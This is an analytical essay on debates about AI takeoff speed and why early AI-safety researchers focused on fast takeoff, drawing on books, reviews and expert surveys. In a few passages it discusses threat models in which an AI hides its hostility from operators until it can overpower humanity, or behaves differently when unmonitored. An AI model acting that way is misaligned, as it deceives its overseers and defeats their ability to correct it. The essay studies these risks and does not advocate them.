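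Years of smooth progress in language models neither refute nor support Byrnes's argument, because he predicts smooth progress until the new design appears. His argument depends on how hard the last stretch of research would be. The transformer, the closest recent precedent, needed years of public work and enormous computing power before it could do much. Byrnes would answer that it needed these because it relied on scale and imitation. The brain shows that a more efficient kind of learning exists, but not that a small team could get from a weak version to a powerful one so quickly. Evolution also had to get the details right. Many well-funded people are now looking for better designs with AI assistance, and one of them might notice a promising early version and develop it gradually.

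### Whether the case for disaster needs a fast takeoff

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will have goals that nobody intended and will kill everyone.

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She wrote that their case still relied on a sudden intelligence explosion, an idea they had once defended at length but hardly defended in the book. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people can study many weaker systems, make mistakes that don't kill everyone, and correct their methods. William MacAskill made a similar criticism in a review he posted online. He thought the book relied on a large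 jump between the AI people can test and the AI that can defeat them, and that researchers could also use weaker AIs to help make stronger ones safe.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the book's argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. The book distinguishes the time before an AI could overpower humanity from the time after. Researchers can experiment only in the first period, because a serious failure in the second would leave nobody to learn from it. Their methods therefore have to work the first time in conditions they have never tested, whether AI took a week or ten years to reach that point.

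Harms is right that a slow takeoff doesn't remove this last step. An AI that becomes able to win a conflict may behave differently even if its abilities have barely changed. In Yudkowsky's 2021 example, the AI waits until it can hide everything from its operators. But the speed and smoothness of progress affect how dangerous the step is. If the last harmless model closely resembles the first dangerous one, testing it provides much better evidence than testing a model a thousand times weaker. Slower progress also gives researchers time to notice that models behave differently when they detect no monitoring. One can therefore defend the book's basic concern without predicting a fast takeoff, but concluding that disaster is almost certain requires further arguments.

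### Institutions and the pace of change

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan proposed a different limit on takeoff in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects on society to be very large, but they think the pace of those effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic program still has to test it, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

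Kapoor and his colleagues take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it must lead to superintelligence. They point to a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and tasks that have no clear answer. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI failures and misuse.

Their view fits Yudkowsky's old remark that a vaccine designed in an hour would still have to wait for permission, and it is a good reason to expect AI to change medicine or law more slowly than it improves on tests. It applies less well to AI research, where one company can own the chips, employ the researchers, run the experiments and use the results without asking customers or regulators to change anything. Institutions would therefore do less to slow a software intelligence explosion than to slow change elsewhere in the economy.

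## Forecast or leverage: the evidence about motives

Early writers on AI risk documented their expectations well, but wrote much less about why they chose to work on the subject. A researcher who thought a fast takeoff was likely could have worked on the same problem as one who thought it was unlikely but worth preparing for. Telling them apart requires looking at the odds they gave and what they did when those odds changed.

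### What each motive predicts

Researchers who work on fast takeoff because they forecast it should be able to state a high probability for it, and should look for other work if that probability falls. Those who chose it for leverage can continue even if they think it unlikely. In the worked example based on Cotton-Barratt's formula, preparing for a fast takeoff was 25 times as valuable as preparing for a slow one when the chance of a fast takeoff was 20%, and would be 150 times as valuable at 60%. A researcher whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% would therefore have no reason to stop. A large influx of other researchers before any takeoff would be a better reason, because fast takeoff would then be much less neglected.

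Someone who assumes a fast takeoff as a conservative design choice doesn't need a view about how likely one is. But they should be glad if a method also works in a slow takeoff, and worried if their own works only in a fast one.

| Reason for working on fast takeoff | Odds the researcher might give | What should change the researcher's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | High | Evidence that takeoff will be slow |
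| Leverage | Low odds are enough | Odds close to zero, or much more safety work by others before takeoff |
| Conservative design | Any | Finding that the method fails in slower takeoffs |

These tests are hard to apply. A researcher who keeps working on fast takeoff after coming to think it unlikely may believe their work could make more difference in that scenario, or may stay because of a job, colleagues and years of training in the subject. The odds people state may also depend on who is asking. Bensinger of MIRI surveyed researchers, and participants in the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* considered whether his employer had influenced the answers.

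Public arguments are not a reliable guide to motives either, because people choose them to suit an audience. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers the web developer Maciej Cegłowski's criticism of the whole subject. It argues that we lose little by starting early if the dangers are easy to avert, but lose a lot by starting late if averting them is difficult but possible. One can accept this argument without expecting a fast takeoff, though MIRI's leaders did expect one. Wentworth likewise argued from leverage while holding a confident forecast.

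### Adamczewski's history and a reply

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), which Tom Adamczewski wrote while working on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, identifies three connected ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from AI with the wrong goals, AI's abilities will make a discontinuous jump, and a catastrophe is therefore likely. The argument relies heavily on the jump, which allows one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and leaves people no chance to correct their mistakes by trial and error. The jump also explains how an AI could hide its hostility until it was too late to respond. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try the same deception first and get caught.

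By 2019 other arguments had become prominent. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts no longer assumed a jump, but still worried about AI with the wrong goals. Other people worried that someone would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were much less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated the people making them.

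Adamczewski distinguished three attitudes among people who prioritise AI. Some rely on arguments that depend on a discontinuity, which they think is probable, so they would have to reconsider their priorities if they came to doubt it. Others have reasons that don't involve a discontinuity. A third group works on AI because a discontinuity is possible and they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future, so its exact probability makes little difference to them. He called these descriptions stylised and expected many people to fall somewhere in between.

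A commenter replied that he had left out an important case, someone who thinks a discontinuity is unlikely but still likely enough to deserve serious attention. Unlike the third group, this person would move to another problem if the odds fell far enough. The commenter's impression was that a large portion of the people motivated by discontinuity put its chance below 50%, and perhaps much lower.

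If that is right, leverage or something close to it mattered a lot. But the commenter admitted they didn't know the community well enough to say how large the portion was, and wondered whether Adamczewski had meant "plausible" when he wrote "probable". Cotton-Barratt and Ord's remark that safety researchers had internalised the case for focusing on fast takeoff is similar evidence, since it is also an informed impression of what other people were thinking.

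There is firmer evidence that some people's concern about AI did not depend on a discontinuity, because they said so themselves. Another commenter on Adamczewski's history wrote that the argument that motivated them most was that AI would have a very large impact and that it was worth trying to make the impact good. Years earlier, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, a participant in an online discussion complained about repeated claims that research on friendly AI was justified only if a hard takeoff was probable. The participant thought an AI that gradually grew strong enough to threaten people would be reason enough. Another participant thought the institute's research direction was the most important one whether takeoff was fast or slow.

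This makes it harder to infer MIRI's motives from its agenda. An AI that rewrites itself over decades also has to keep its goals intact through each change, so a person could work on the tiling problem without expecting a fast takeoff. The connection between the two comes from statements by MIRI's leaders.

By January 2019, people had mixed reasons for thinking AI safety mattered. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) describes how widely those reasons varied among attendees at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. It distinguishes at least six arguments that a person could accept or reject separately, which its author had previously seen as parts of one idea. This is good evidence about motives in 2019, but weak evidence about those of the much smaller group who worked on the subject in 2005.

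### What the surveys asked

The first useful survey comes from the period when fast takeoff dominated writing on AI risk. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers collected in 2012 and 2013 from 170 of the 549 people invited. The survey asked them to assume that a machine would someday be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within thirty. The median answers were as follows.

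| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Even the group committed to building general AI thought a takeoff of two years or less was unlikely. Two years is also a loose limit, since most writers used "fast takeoff" to mean hours to months. One reader of the results pointed out that AI might get well past human level in under two years just because developers put far more effort into a method that worked, and thought this quite different from a hard takeoff. The mean answer for two years was 19%, nearly twice the median, so a minority must have given much higher odds.

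Müller and Bostrom did not ask what people worked on, and most of their respondents were not safety researchers. Still, their results suggest that anyone who concentrated on fast takeoff around 2012 either disagreed with typical expert opinion or had a reason to work on it even if it was unlikely. Leverage could have been such a reason. If a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much safety work as a fast one, preparing for a fast takeoff is about 11 times as valuable as preparing for a slow one when its probability is 10%, and about five times as valuable when its probability is 5%. If early work is also only a tenth as relevant to a fast takeoff, those ratios drop to about 1.1 and 0.5. So someone who accepted the survey's odds could still have defended the early focus, but only with fairly favourable assumptions about how much early work would help.

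In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 safety and governance researchers at leading organisations, including MIRI, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the permanent loss of most of what people could hope for from the future, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.

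The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. But respondents disagreed strongly, and for every scenario at least one of them answered 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as about a fair die).

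In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. They had all stayed in the field, which suggests that the scenario was not their only reason for joining. However, the survey probably did not reach people who had left because they lowered their estimate.

Clarke and colleagues warned that the drop doesn't necessarily mean people had come to doubt fast takeoff. The estimates are shares of the total risk, so one can fall because respondents raised their estimates of other risks. Suppose a researcher gives a 4% chance to a catastrophe of the "Superintelligence" kind and 1% to all other AI catastrophes combined. The first then makes up 80% of the total. If the researcher later raises the others to 16% and changes nothing else, that share falls to 20%. The scenario also combines claims about speed, a single AI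 and that AI's goals, and a respondent might have come to doubt any of them.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a hard takeoff likely, though they differed on how hard it would be, and one thought it unlikely. These counts are not a reliable tally of expert opinion, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone and nobody from MIRI was available. David Krueger, an interviewee, found it highly plausible that the world would go from near-normal to out-of-control superhuman AI in under a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

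By then, believing in fast takeoff no longer implied favouring MIRI's kind of research. Krueger wanted work that would persuade governments to regulate AI, such as explaining to policymakers how little anyone understands about neural networks. Cotra favoured testing the behaviour of existing models.

Seven of the experts expected human-level AI to resemble current language models, and two of those seven would have concentrated on such models however likely that was. They said researchers can study a language model now but can't study a system that nobody has invented. This argument for language models rests on leverage, because people could do useful experiments on them. A decade earlier, in 2014, leverage had been a reason to focus on fast takeoff, since few people would have time to work on it.

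*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. It has no question about takeoff speed, but the organisers did ask when AI would be able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and whether the field should spend more or less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Those who gave even odds of this level of automation by 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more, and those who gave later dates leaned clearly towards less. So, in this group, priorities were related to at least one kind of forecast. But the results can't show whether forecasts or leverage explains the priorities, because someone who expects AI soon may also think that only a few people will have time to help. One critic said that the organisers had invited mostly like-minded people and given them memos arguing for particular priorities.

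### Researchers who changed direction

Yudkowsky came closest to saying in advance what would change his plans. In 2013 he said he would have left much of the problem of human values to companies if he had seen a gradual commercial route to an AI that understood those values. Someone motivated by a forecast should give this kind of answer. He has not had to act on it since, because he considers gradual progress before AI far exceeds people to be weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

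MIRI gave up its newer lines of research and later turned to policy. It dropped the research because those efforts had largely failed, so that decision is not evidence of how fast its leaders expected takeoff to be.

It is hard to find clear cases of a researcher dropping a project because fast takeoff came to look less likely. Garfinkel is a partial example. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer session, he explained that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still considered AI safety and governance high priorities. 80,000 Hours (2020), a careers organisation that had interviewed him, reported that he supported the field's continued growth. It also acknowledged that the arguments he criticised had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes.

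In hindsight, Garfinkel defended the earlier choices with an argument that resembles leverage reasoning. He thought so few people were working on AI safety and governance in 2017 that the effective altruism community might not have put too much into them, even if it had been wrong about the danger. He added that people should still be nervous if they had made good decisions based on badly mistaken beliefs.

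Several other researchers chose machine learning over MIRI's mathematics. During the same session, one participant attributed this to their training, assuming that people who know machine learning prefer to study it. Rohin Shah, one of those researchers, corrected this, saying that he had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Christiano had studied theoretical computer science, and Adam Gleave had worked on distributed systems, as far as he could remember. Shah suspected they had all disagreed with MIRI's approach and expected machine learning to be more useful. Shah's account is better evidence than most because he was describing his own choice, but he did not say how much of the disagreement was about takeoff.

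Christiano's case suggests that forecasts of takeoff speed may have had little influence on what researchers worked on. He was the best-known advocate of the slow-takeoff view, yet in 2022 he still gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance. Under the simple version of Cotton-Barratt's formula, that would have been ample reason to prepare for one. His work on prosaic AI didn't depend on takeoff speed, so he didn't have to choose between preparing for a fast takeoff and a slow one.

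In the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, gave another reason for the older research. He said that when MIRI did much of its theoretical work, there was no capable general-purpose AI to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. Once the models improved, he thought the best work was all empirical. On this account, researchers moved from theory to empirical work because of better models, and they could have done so without changing their minds about takeoff.

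### Assumptions that become forecasts

A group might adopt fast takeoff as a planning assumption and, after years of writing about it, begin to treat it as a prediction. Tomasik saw this danger at the time and warned against confusing "acting as if" with believing, but his warning does not show that anyone made the mistake.

There are some signs that readers did. Clarke and colleagues regretted naming their scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many others, and thought theirs was just the one most people remembered. Bostrom's forecast allowed for a takeoff of several years, but a reader who remembers a single AI quickly taking over the world has forgotten that. Garfinkel also thought people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. If so, their followers may have been more certain of the danger than those prominent members were.

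This explanation doesn't account for the origin of the idea, because Yudkowsky had already predicted sudden jumps in 1998, three years before he drew up his table of design assumptions. For later readers, the evidence is suggestive at best. Stronger evidence would be a record of the same people raising their odds of fast takeoff over several years without any new argument to justify the increase.

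### Taking the scenario from a few writers

People who joined later may have accepted fast takeoff because the few established writers did. The evidence that deference was common is fairly good, though almost all of it is recollection. Four of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that many people in the field did not think enough for themselves. The interviewer's summary names Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom among the few leaders whose views some people adopt too readily. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many were deferring without realising it. Nine of the 17 also criticised the field's reliance on long theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's.

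Garfinkel recalled that a few years before 2020, many people in effective altruism who cared about the long-term future felt strongly that general AI would probably arrive suddenly and soon. People wondered whether to advise students against starting a doctorate in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time they finished. He warned that he might be exaggerating and was unsure what he had believed himself. He found the later shift away from this view puzzling, because many of the arguments for continuous progress could have been made over a decade earlier, and some had been.

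The participant whom Shah corrected remembered the period differently. This participant recalled that staff at important organisations were already saying in summer 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture, and that rapid takeoff did not seem a common view at a strategy meeting the following winter. By the same account, newcomers had arrived who agreed more with Christiano, while few individuals had changed their minds. Shah said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. The participant did agree with Garfinkel about deference, and recalled people in 2016 studying brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand from some supposed authority.

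None of this shows how many people deferred about takeoff speed, since they may have deferred about other things, such as how soon AI would arrive. Also, according to Clarke and colleagues, almost all the alternatives to the "Superintelligence" scenario had become prominent only in the four years or so before their survey. A newcomer in 2014 who read the available work and found it convincing would therefore have reached the same view as one who simply trusted its authors.

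The apparent change in opinion may partly reflect a change in who counted as part of the field. One commenter on Adamczewski's history pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but others did not yet count them as part of the AI safety community.
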